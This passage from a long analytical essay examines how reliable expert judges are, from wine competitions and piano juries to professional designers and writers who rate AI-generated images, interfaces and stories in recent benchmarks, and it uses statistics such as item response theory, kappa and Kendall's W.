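Cseh and Jeffries call for experiments on how each choice affects the ratings, and for a debate about which rules are essential and which can vary by field, but they don't propose a fixed protocol. They list questions that remained unanswered some 35 years after Amabile introduced the method, including what kind of expertise a task requires and how many judges are needed to establish consensus.

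### Judges as measuring instruments

Averaging gives every judge the same weight. Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed in 2019 that researchers should stop assuming that judges are interchangeable. Their judge response theory borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many large examinations. An examiner knows that some questions are harder than others, and that some distinguish strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. Myszkowski and Storme treat each judge as such a question and each work as a candidate. In a common model of this type, the probability that judge $j$ gives work $i$ a score of at least $k$ is

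$$P(x_{ij} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the creativity of work $i$, which the model estimates from all the ratings. The threshold $b_{jk}$ is the level of creativity at which a work has a 50% chance of getting a $k or better from judge $j$, so a severe judge has high thresholds. The judge's discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply their scores respond to differences between works.

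Suppose two judges have the same threshold of 0 for awarding at least a 4, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5. Take a good work with $\theta = 1$ and a weak one with $\theta = -1$. The sharper judge gives the good work at least a 4 with probability 0.88 and the weak one with probability 0.12. The other judge does so with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38. A 4 from the sharper judge is therefore much stronger evidence of quality, and the model gives it more weight, whereas a plain average weights both judges equally.

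The model also replaces the single reliability figure with one that depends on the quality of the work. A judge's ratings are most informative for works near that judge's thresholds. If everyone on a panel gives top marks to any competent work, the panel can separate bad work from competent work but not competent work from excellent work. Cronbach's alpha could still be high if the batch contained enough bad work. A panel choosing between several strong AI systems needs precision at the top of the scale, which alpha does not measure.

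Item response theory has not become routine in creativity research. In *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement*, a book for creativity researchers, Myszkowski (2024) notes that the theory is largely absent from textbooks, courses and popular statistical software. It also needs a good deal of data. On a six-point scale, each judge has five threshold parameters and one discrimination parameter, so a panel of eight designers rating 30 works would require estimating 48 judge parameters from 240 ratings, in addition to the quality of each work.

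In this form the model also shares a more basic limitation with Dawid and Skene's. It assumes that all the works lie on one scale of creativity, so it gives a designer with consistent but unusual taste a low discrimination and little weight, just as it does a designer who isn't paying attention.

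## Competition juries tested on the same work twice

Researchers who use the consensual assessment technique usually ask each judge to score each work once, so they learn how much judges agree with each other but not how consistently a judge would score the same work repeatedly. Wine competitions make this consistency easier to study, because a judge tasting thirty unlabelled glasses can be served the same wine three times without knowing it.

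### Wine judges and hidden duplicates

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owns a winery in California. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he began to wonder how wines like his own could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the experiment that followed, which ran at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples of one wine poured from the same bottle.

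About 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges scored wines they disliked more consistently than wines they liked, so rejections were more reliable than medals.

The judge, the wine and the bottle were all the same, so neither severity nor taste can explain the differences. They are occasion noise, which here includes tiredness and the effect of the previous glass. The test probably understates that noise, because each judge tasted all three samples in one flight, which left out day-to-day changes in mood.

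But the 10% figure makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were. A judge who gave a wine its usual medal 70% of the time would have only about a one-in-three chance of doing so three times in a row, and a one-point change in score could change the medal. In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) used a fairer measure, a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. He suggested 0.7 as the minimum for an expert. Fewer than 30% of judges reached it, either at the State Fair or in a separate study by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden. Hodgson chose the threshold himself, but the second study makes it less likely that the State Fair had simply picked poor judges.

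Hodgson also compared the results of 13 American competitions. *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) quotes the main figures. Of 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, and 84% of those winners received no award in another competition. Chance alone could produce such figures. If each of four competitions gave every wine a 15% chance of gold and a 43% chance of no award, about 48% of wines would win at least one gold, and 84% of those winners would receive no award in at least one other competition. But competent panels with different tastes could also produce them, because each competition had its own judges. Only the hidden triplicates show that much of the inconsistency comes from individual judges disagreeing with themselves.

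One of the State Fair's judges replied to Hodgson in *Wine competitions: are they a hoax?* that nobody is infallible when tasting 30 or more wines, and that competitions use panels for this reason. Averaging the judges' scores reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the judges share, such as marking down whatever comes first.

### Running order in a piano competition

Amabile solved this by showing each judge the works in a different random order. A concert jury can't do that, because all its members hear the same pianist at the same time. The organisers of Belgium's Queen Elisabeth competition, one of the most demanding in classical music, instead draw the order of performance by lot.

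Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, describes how the Queen Elisabeth piano competition works. About 85 pianists enter, and they play in an order that is drawn before the first round and kept to the end. Twelve reach the final, where two play each evening for six evenings. The finalists have one week to learn a concerto written for the competition, which the jury has never heard either. The 2025 final also had twelve pianists, six evenings and a newly written work, according to the competition's *Final piano 2025* (2025).

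Because performance order is drawn at random, the pianists in each position should be equally talented on average over many competitions, and position should not affect a ranking based only on talent. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that position did affect rankings, especially in piano contests. Pianists who appeared first were less likely to rank near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, also found that later performers tended to rank better.

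Ginsburgh's explanation is that judges grow more lenient as they get used to the new concerto, both over the week and between the two performances of an evening. The results fit this, but they would also fit a difference in the playing. A pianist who has to open the final may be more nervous and play worse. In that case the jury judged the performance accurately, but the ranking is still a biased measure of talent because the schedule put that pianist at a disadvantage.

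Order effects also appear in some other competitions, but not all. *Expert judgment versus public opinion*, a study of the Eurovision Song Contest, found that factors unrelated to quality affected the results of expert juries, though less than those of public votes. Kurt Rotthoff (2015) found no order bias in elite gymnastics. Gymnastics judges apply a detailed code of points and deductions, which may leave less room for their standards to drift, but a null result in one sport can't establish the reason.

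### Why later success is a poor test of a jury

One way to check a jury is to see whether its winners go on to do well. Winners of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition do, but this could be because the jury picked the best pianists or because a high rank brought them the concerts and recording contracts that make a career. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the random draw for the order of performance to separate the two explanations.

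In outline, a pianist's later success depends on rank, on talent and on everything else:

$$\text{success}_i = a + b\,\text{rank}_i + c\,\text{talent}_i + u_i$$

Nobody can observe talent directly, so a simple comparison of high-ranked and low-ranked pianists mixes the effect of rank, $b$, with the effect of talent, $c$. But the draw changes rank without changing talent. Suppose that pianists who play second each evening finish one place higher on average than those who play first, and that critics later rate them two points higher. The draw can't have made them better pianists, so the higher rank must account for the two points. Economists call this an instrumental variable method, with the draw as the instrument.

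The data cover 132 finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Ginsburgh and van Ours measured a pianist's success by how many of three record catalogues listed them and by the total of twelve music critics' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 48. In a simple comparison, pianists received 1.5 more points from the critics for each place higher they ranked. The estimate was 2.4 points when the researchers used only the part of the ranking predicted by their instrumental variables. The estimate for catalogues likewise rose from 0.09 to 0.19 per place, so a higher rank itself seems to have helped pianists' careers.

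If the jury had mostly recognised pianists who would have succeeded anyway, removing talent from the comparison should have reduced the effect of rank. The effect grew instead, which counts against the jury, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.7 points, which includes the simple figure, so the data don't show how well the jury detects talent. Ginsburgh writes that the finalists are probably not ranked according to talent. But the order effect shows only that something besides talent affects the ranking, and a jury could hear real differences between pianists and still be too hard on the first one to play.

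The method has weak points too. One of the two order variables identifies the pianist who opened the whole final, and there were only eleven such pianists. The researchers also used gender as an instrument, which is not random like the draw. Record companies and critics may treat men and women differently whatever the jury decides, and the method would then wrongly attribute that difference to rank. Even the draw could affect careers directly if critics in the hall also warmed to the concerto as the week went on.

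Still, the central problem in validating a jury is that its verdict can affect the later success used to test it. If a jury ranked musicians at random, its winners would get the publicity and the contracts, and twenty years later their careers would make the jury seem an excellent judge of music. A fair test has to use a measure that the verdict did not influence.

Ginsburgh compared film and book prizes with how the works fared later. For films, he checked Oscar winners from 1950 to 1980 against three lists of the best films ever made, all compiled in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy did not choose the film that later critics considered the best. In 1952 it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and did not nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three. For the Booker Prize, he counted the editions of each book published 11 to 20 years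 after its nomination. Only three of 14 winners had more editions than any other book on their shortlists. With about five books on a shortlist, winners picked at random would have come first about as often.

Both comparisons are imperfect tests of the original judges. The lists of great films record the opinions of other experts, whose tastes also follow fashion, and the number of editions reflects demand as much as quality. The Booker result is also weak evidence about whether the jury can tell a good novel from a weak one, since every shortlisted book has already been chosen over most of the entries. Choosing among the last few is harder, and Ginsburgh suggests that juries might do better to name several nominees without ranking them. The Queen Elisabeth organisers have partly done this since 1993, ranking only the first six finalists.

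### Shared taste, private taste and inconsistency

Hodgson's triplicates show how inconsistent each judge is, but not how much of the disagreement between judges comes from taste. In 2006 Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to measure this for facial beauty by having people rate the same faces twice. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) explains his method and applies it to art.

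"Shared taste" here is $\sigma^2_w$, the variance between works, and "private taste" is $\sigma^2_t$. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private part of the two together:

$$b_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_t}{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_w}$$

An index of 0 means that all stable preferences are shared, and 1 means that they are all private. A second version, $b_2$, also counts differences in severity as private taste, on the assumption that people who give higher ratings overall like everything more and aren't just using the scale differently. For faces, Hönekopp found that stable preferences were about half shared and half private.

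Leder and colleagues asked 95 women, mostly psychology students, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. About half rated the images by their own taste. The others guessed how much people in general would like them.

| Share of total variance | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
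| Shared taste | 15.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 38.2% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Severity | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Shifts between sessions | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Remaining inconsistency | 22.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 19.6% |

When the women followed their own taste, about three quarters of their stable preference for abstract paintings was personal (a beholder index of 0.74), compared with just over a third for faces (0.36).

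The same table separates taste from inconsistency, which a single round of judging cannot do. Leaving aside severity and the small shifts between sessions, private taste (46.5) accounted for about two thirds of the women's disagreement about paintings, and inconsistency (22.6) for about one third. For faces, the split was closer to 60 to 40. If designers resembled these students, Hopkins and colleagues would be mostly right that disagreement about creative work reflects taste, but a good part of it would still be inconsistency.

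That proportion varies with the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.37 with other people's. Read as shares of variance, these figures give 37% shared judgment, 25% private judgment and 38% noise, so noise was a larger share than private judgment. For ratings of gender, the corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which puts private judgment at only about 8%.

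Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, extended the comparison to landscapes and buildings. People agreed fairly well about which faces and landscapes they liked, and much less about artworks and the interiors and exteriors of buildings. A second task, in which participants pressed keys rapidly to keep a favourite image on the screen, gave the same pattern (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). When the same people judged landscapes and building exteriors, they were equally consistent with themselves about both. The lower agreement about buildings must therefore have come from differences in taste, since noisier judgements would also have lowered self-consistency. Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter more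 to everyday decisions, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

Most of these participants were laypeople, but art history students did not consistently agree more than psychology students in *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020). Fifty students from each field rated three abstract artworks, and lines and colours taken from them, on 14 scales in two sessions at least two days apart. Both groups largely agreed on whether a whole artwork was warm or cold. Liking was mainly a private judgement, with a beholder index of 0.81 for the art historians and 0.91 for the psychologists. Three artworks are very few, and Specker and colleagues had picked fairly similar ones, which leaves less for people to agree about. When they repeated the study with 50 new laypeople, the general pattern held but individual figures changed considerably. The index for happy or sad,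 for example, fell from 0.41 in the original sample to 0.21. They therefore advise readers to look only at whether a rating is mainly shared or mainly private, and the same caution applies to the percentages from Leder and colleagues.

### Designers and briefs

Specker and colleagues add that graphic designers and illustrators, who work with lines and colours themselves, might give different results from art history students. A limited search found no study or AI design benchmark in which professional designers judged the same work twice.

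High agreement between designers can still limit how noisy their judgments are, because erratic judges can't agree closely with each other. In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, a 2026 experiment in art and design education, three experts rated students' work. The reliability of a single expert was 0.82 for the aesthetic quality of the final artworks and 0.68 for the originality of the ideas. If the experts judged independently, severity, taste and noise together made up at most 18% of the variance in the aesthetic ratings and 32% in the originality ratings. The single-judge reliabilities in Jeffries's study are much lower, so they put hardly any limit on noise.

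Wine and piano playing may be poor guides to design. Tasting many wines in a row dulls the palate, and a performance is gone once it ends, whereas a designer can compare two layouts side by side. A brief also narrows what judges are asked, partly to descriptive questions, and people agree more on those than on what they like. The absence of an order effect in gymnastics also supports this view.

Ginsburgh (2016), in *On Judging Art and Wine*, takes the opposite view, that evaluating wine is very close to evaluating art. How well the comparison fits design probably depends on the task. Checking whether a banner has the right logo and dimensions is not much like judging wine, but scoring thirty banners for visual appeal is more like it, and the designer may have little time for each one. The designers in Peng and colleagues' study had about nine seconds for each pair of screens, if they kept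 to the planned 90 minutes.

A brief that asks for work that will appeal to an audience doesn't remove taste either. The designer has to predict what other people like, much as half the women in the Vienna experiment did. For paintings, asking them to predict this raised the shared part of their ratings by only two percentage points, while inconsistency rose by more than eight. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. Professional designers presumably know their audiences better than psychology students know other people's taste in abstract art, but how much better is an empirical question.

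Hodgson's method would have to be changed to test designers' consistency, because a designer who saw the same poster three times in an afternoon would recognise it. Larger sets of images, which limited the effect of memory in Pombo and colleagues' study, would work better, though researchers would have to pay the designers twice.

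## Professional designers judging AI images, video and interfaces

AI design benchmarks have so far had designers judge the work only once. A single round of judging can't separate taste from occasion noise, but it can show which questions designers agree on and at what stage of a project. Hopkins and colleagues built the Human Creativity Benchmark to find this out. They call agreement on shared professional standards, such as legible text, "convergence", and legitimate differences of taste "divergence".

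Twenty-eight freelancers from 13 countries judged the AI models' work, with about five judges in each of five domains: advertising images, brand images, product videos, desktop apps and landing pages (the web pages that people reach by clicking an advertisement). Four models competed in each domain. The briefs drew on professionals' work and followed a job through three stages. In ideation the models proposed new directions, in mockup they developed a chosen direction into a fuller design, and in refinement they made specific edits to a nearly finished design.

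For each brief, a judge saw the four outputs two at a time, in random order and without model names, and picked the better one in each of the six pairs. The judge then saw the resulting ranking and explained it in writing. Finally, the judge scored every output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence (whether it follows the brief), usability (whether a professional could use it) and visual appeal.

Hopkins and colleagues report roughly 15,000 judgments, including 5,940 pairwise comparisons. But the shares they publish imply 495 completed rounds of six comparisons each, or 2,970 comparisons. They seem to have counted each comparison twice, once for each output.

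### Agreement by criterion

Judges agreed more about prompt adherence, which anyone can check against the brief, than about visual appeal, as Hopkins and colleagues expected. But the paper shows this only in a chart and doesn't give coefficients for the individual criteria in its text or tables, so the size of the difference is unclear. The judges' comments are consistent with the finding. They described unreadable text and outputs that didn't follow the instructions as plain failures, and wrote more about taste once the outputs were competent.

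The three scores also overlap a good deal. At the refinement stage, usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.818, so they shared about two thirds of their variance. Attractive designs may be more usable, but judges who like an image may also score it higher on everything. Ranking the outputs before scoring them encourages this. Outputs scored 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those scored 1, but because of this order it is unclear whether usability decided the rankings or judges chose scores to match them.

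Scores for prompt adherence and visual appeal sometimes diverge. Refined advertising images from Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image averaged almost the same for prompt adherence (4.00 and 4.03) but differed by nearly a full point for visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97).

The overlap was greater still in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025). Its 255 online raters, who were not selected as professionals, scored drawings by artists, non-artists and an image model on five scales, including liking, vividness and originality. A single factor accounted for 81.8% of the variance in their ratings. The five scales therefore provided little more information than one would have, though this overall impression was enough to rank the artists' drawings first and the model's unaided drawings last. The image model was a version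 of Stable Diffusion, so the ranking is weak evidence about current image generators.

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does give an agreement figure for each criterion, though for a different kind of visual work. Language models wrote illustrated solutions to school science and mathematics problems. Twenty graduate students, 15 in science and technology subjects and five in education, rated the same 30 solutions as poor, acceptable or high quality on each of seven criteria. The raters were not designers. An automated grader also scored the solutions.

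| Criterion | Agreement among raters (alpha) | Correlation with automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence of the text | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Match between diagram and problem | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Effectiveness as teaching | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Typographic clarity | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Coordination of text and diagrams | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Layout of diagram elements | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Visual consistency across diagrams | 0.30 | 0.47 |

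This resembles the pattern Hopkins and colleagues describe, in which raters agree on accuracy and disagree on looks, although the layout criterion covers things that seem about as checkable as prompt adherence. These are whether elements overlap, whether the spacing is readable and whether the drawing follows the conventions of its subject. Two raters can both see that a label covers a line and still disagree about whether this makes the diagram poor or merely acceptable.

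Before scoring, the raters trained by studying a good and a bad example for each criterion and discussing borderline cases, with particular attention to layout and visual consistency. They still agreed least on those two criteria. Agreement on visual consistency may have been low because the solutions varied little; the automated grader gave all ten models average scores between 82% and 92%. That explanation works less well for layout, where the averages ran from 48% to 85%.

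Twenty raters are enough to give a reliable average even for layout. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel reliability of about 0.90. If Bi and colleagues compared the automated grader with the panel's average, noise in the human scores can't explain why the correlation was only 0.39. They suggest that the grader missed overlapping elements and misaligned labels that people noticed easily, which would explain its poor match with the raters but not why the raters disagreed with each other.

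### Agreement by stage

Hopkins and colleagues report Kendall's W by stage for two of their five domains. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 in ideation to 0.436 in mockup and 0.549 in refinement. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293 and then rose to 0.333.

The researchers attribute the rise for advertising images to a shift in what judges looked at. Typography made up 3% of the themes in judges' comments at the ideation stage and about 34% at refinement, and it is easier to check whether text is legible than whether an idea is promising. With landing pages, one model's early designs stood out, but by refinement all four models produced acceptable pages and judges increasingly cited personal preference for their choices.

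Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. The gap between the best-rated and worst-rated model, averaged over the three criteria, shrank for landing pages from 0.91 points in ideation to 0.29 in both later stages. For advertising images, it grew from 0.34 to 0.75 and then stayed at about 0.71. Agreement fell for landing pages as the gap shrank and rose for advertising images as it grew. The change in the gap accounts for most of this pattern without any change in the judges' criteria, but it doesn't explain the second rise in agreement on advertising images. The effects of the gap and the judges' criteria are also hard to separate, because illegible text in an image both attracts comments about typography and widens the gap.

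In any case, two domains that moved in opposite directions can't support a general rule that professionals agree more as a design nears completion.

### Agreement about models and about single outputs

Hopkins and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each model at each stage. Of the 60 values, 12 are negative and the median is about 0.14. Each alpha measures only whether judges agree about which of one model's outputs are better than its others, so the low values don't show that the judges had almost nothing in common.

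Suppose two judges score two landing pages by model A and two by model B:

| Page | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first page | 4 | 5 |
| A, second page | 5 | 4 |
| B, first page | 2 | 3 |
| B, second page | 3 | 2 |

Both judges prefer every page by model A to every page by model B, but they don't agree at all about which of A's pages are better. Across both models, the squared difference between two scores for the same page averages 1, and the squared difference between any two scores in the table averages 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.86 = 0.65. For model A's pages alone, the first average is still 1 but the second drops to 0.67, so alpha falls to 1 − 1/0.67 = −0.5.

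The opposite can happen too. Judges might agree about which image best suits each brief while the winning model changes from one brief to the next. To tell the two situations apart, one can put all the rankings from a stage into a single calculation of W. Agreement then counts only if it favours the same models brief after brief. A model that wins a share $p_k$ of its pairwise comparisons has an average rank of $4 - 3p_k$, and the formula for W reduces to

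$$W_{\text{all}} = \frac{9}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Each stage in these two domains has 30 rankings, so random choices would give a W of about 0.03. Hopkins and colleagues presumably calculated their published W separately for each brief, where five judges choosing at random would give about 0.2.

| Domain and stage | Published W | W across all briefs | Average alpha within one model |
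|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Advertising images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In landing-page ideation, the judges consistently preferred Claude Opus 4.6, which won 80% of its comparisons, but they did not agree about which of its pages were best. With refined advertising images, no model won consistently, but the judges agreed somewhat about which of each model's images worked, and the published W is the highest of the six. By the last stage of landing pages, they agreed little about either the models or the individual pages.

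These differences affect how the verdicts can be used. The landing-page result from ideation supports ranking the models. The result for refined advertising images would help someone choose an image for a particular brief, but it gives little reason to prefer one model in general. The alphas probably understate agreement, because some judges score more harshly than others.

### Two meanings of "win rate"

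Hopkins and colleagues use "win rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins, which averages 50% across the four models. The other, in their main table of results, is the share of rounds in which a model came first, and those shares add up to 100%. The two can rank models differently, as they do for brand images at the ideation stage:

| Model | Came first | Won pairwise comparisons |
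|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 38% | 49% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 33% | 63% |
| Flux 2 Max | 17% | 50% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12% | 38% |

Gemini came first most often but lost about half its comparisons, so it must also have finished near the bottom fairly often. These mixed results more likely came from Gemini doing very well on some briefs and badly on others than from judges disagreeing about its style. The alpha for its images at this stage was 0.59, among the highest in the study, so the judges largely agreed about which ones were good.

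The choice of measure also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that no model led all three stages in any domain. Gemini led all three stages for brand images when measured by first places. GPT Image 1.5 led the first two stages for advertising images when measured by pairwise comparisons, and tied for the lead in the third, although Hopkins and colleagues describe it as dropping to third place. The conclusion is safer for landing pages and product videos, where the leading model changed between stages on both measures.

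### Taste or error

Hopkins and colleagues claim that disagreement about creative work is a matter of taste. No judge repeated a judgment, so the claim rests mainly on what the judges wrote. One judge of desktop apps reported choosing by "personal opinion and taste". A brand designer thought "all four images could be used as brand visuals" and favoured the ones that felt more dynamic and human.

The second comment only partly supports the claim. The designer had an aesthetic reason for choosing, but also found all four images acceptable. When a judge has to choose between works that seem nearly equal, a small change of mood can reverse the choice.

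The existing data allow a partial check for this kind of inconsistency. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed ranking fits all three choices. The six comparisons between four outputs have 64 possible combinations of results, of which only 24 fit a ranking, so a judge who chose at random would produce a contradiction in 62.5% of rounds. Counting the contradictions would give a rough minimum for noise within a sitting, though it would miss changes between days. Hopkins and colleagues do not report such a count.

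Peng and colleagues collected more detailed reasons in their study of app screens. They invited their 20 designers back, and 13 explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the panel almost evenly. The language model GPT-5 sorted the 1,378 explanations into four recurring trade-offs. Some designers preferred sparse screens, and others preferred dense ones that showed more options at once. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about decorative pictures, and about whether a screen should emphasise one main action or display many features.

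This is better evidence of taste than a general appeal to personal preference, because it identifies where the designers' tastes differ. Showing that those tastes are stable would also require evidence that each designer keeps taking the same side. On the return visit, the screen showed designers their earlier choices and asked for a reason, so some may have justified a choice they would no longer have made. Having them judge the pairs afresh would have tested stability directly.

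Another of Peng and colleagues' results suggests that many of the disagreements were close calls. Designers answered "much better" more often on the types of screen where they agreed, with a correlation of 0.774 across 20 types. If their tastes were strongly opposed, they would often have given that answer on the screens that divided them. Designers chose the same version of a form 72% of the time, but agreed only 54% to 57% of the time on login, camera, media player and terms pages, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures for single types are rough because each type had only about five of the 100 design briefs. Haste may also have added noise. Peng and colleagues planned for 90 minutes, whereas participants in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, which also used 600 pairs of screens, took between two and a half and four hours.

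Personal taste may still account for a large share of the disagreement between judges, as both the models trained on individual designers' choices and the Vienna study of abstract paintings suggest. But neither shows how large that share is when professionals judge AI work against a brief.

Hopkins and colleagues also have a commercial interest in finding that differences between professionals are useful information rather than partly noise. They all work for Contra, the freelance network that supplied the judges, and Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data* offers its members' judgments to AI companies for evaluating and tuning their models. That doesn't make the claim wrong, and they have published the data for others to examine, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

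### Averages and rules as ground truth

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, take the more usual approach of averaging out disagreement. They recruited 51 professional interface designers and kept the ratings of 44 after quality control. After studying shared criteria and examples, three designers initially scored each of 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour, typography and layout. The averages of the retained scores became the ground truth for testing AI models as critics. Seven leading models' scores correlated with these averages at between 0.50 and 0.57.

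Deng and colleagues describe the correlation of 0.57 as moderate agreement, but how good it is depends on how reliable the designers were. In Jeffries's study, a single graphic designer's ratings had a reliability of 0.25 to 0.36, which implies 0.50 to 0.63 for the average of three designers. Even a model that predicted the profession's common view perfectly could correlate with that average at no more than 0.71 to 0.79, which would make 0.57 look considerably better. Shared criteria and a wide variety of pages may well have made Deng and colleagues' designers more reliable than Jeffries's, which would raise the maximum possible correlation.

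For another part of the benchmark, Deng and colleagues added specific faults, such as irregular spacing, to good pages, making 660 pairs in which the worse version was known. The best model picked out the damaged version about 91% of the time, but it got the version, the kind of fault and its location all correct in only 24.7% of cases. When two other models scored the pages separately, they gave more than 80% of the damaged versions the same overall score as the originals. An automated grader can therefore agree moderately with designers about whole pages and still miss deliberately added faults.

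Using a known fault removes the noise in the ground truth, but it makes the benchmark depend on the guidelines that define a fault. Deng and colleagues wrote theirs with three senior designers. Some guidelines, such as minimum contrast for text, follow published accessibility standards. Others are conventions, such as keeping accent colours to about a tenth of the page. The designers in Peng and colleagues' study disagreed about choices like this, with some preferring restrained colours and others saturated ones. Showing the pairs to designers who did not help write the guidelines would show which faults other professionals also regard as faults.

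## Professional writers judging AI fiction

Deng and colleagues damaged web pages on purpose, so they knew which version was worse. This is harder to do with short stories, because few faults in fiction break a written rule. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues instead asked professional writers what makes a story creative and turned their answers into 14 pass-or-fail questions. They called the set the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after an older test that scores people's ideas for fluency (how many), flexibility (how varied), originality and elaboration (how detailed).

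### Fourteen questions about a story

The questions came from eight people: three university teachers of creative writing, three master's students in fiction, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to write up to five measures of a story's quality under each of the four Torrance headings. They then read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and revised their lists, which together contained 126 measures. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 groups and kept the best-worded measure from each. GPT-4 rewrote any that weren't already questions and drafted an explanation of each question. Three experts checked and corrected the explanations.

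This procedure gave a few people a lot of influence. One lecturer contributed to ten of the 14 tests and alone proposed two of them, on the story's ending and on its balance between inner life and outward action. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the tests may favour Western literary fiction. For example, a story told strictly from one point of view may fail the test for diverse perspectives.

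Ten new experts tried the tests on 48 stories. Twelve were from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more of about the same length, working from one-sentence summaries of the originals' plots. The experts were four university teachers, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees. Three of them judged each *New Yorker* story alongside the three AI stories based on it, without knowing who or what had written each one, and gave a reason for every verdict.

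The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. These models are long out of date, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest. The agreement figures remain more relevant because they describe the judges. They are values of Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. The last column is a calculation explained below the table.

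| Test | *New Yorker* pass rate | AI pass rate | Kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original theme and content | 75% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Subtext as well as surface meaning | 89% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Natural, earned ending | 92% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Diverse, convincing perspectives | 72% | 15% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Original form | 64% | 4% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Freedom from clichés | 92% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
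| Narrative pacing | 94% | 41% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 89% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Metaphor, idiom and allusion | 89% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Believable world | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Balance of inner and outer life | 92% | 24% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Developed characters | 61% | 14% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Coherence | 92% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 92% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

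The order is surprising given the results for visual work, where raters agreed most on things they could check. The writers agreed most on theme and subtext, which seem like matters of interpretation. They agreed least on coherence, which had the highest agreement among the graduate students who rated illustrated school problems. Nor did the judges agree more on qualities that many experts had thought important. Six of the original eight experts had asked for well-developed characters, but the judges' kappa on whether a story had them was only 0.31.

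### Agreement about stories or about their source

Much of this pattern depends on how far apart the *New Yorker* and AI stories were. Suppose the judges could tell the four sources apart but agreed on nothing else, so that each judge passed stories from source $s$ at its overall rate, $p_s$, and otherwise at random. With $\bar p$ for the average of the four rates, kappa would be

$$\kappa_{\text{source}} = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}(p_s - \bar p)^2}{\bar p(1 - \bar p)}$$

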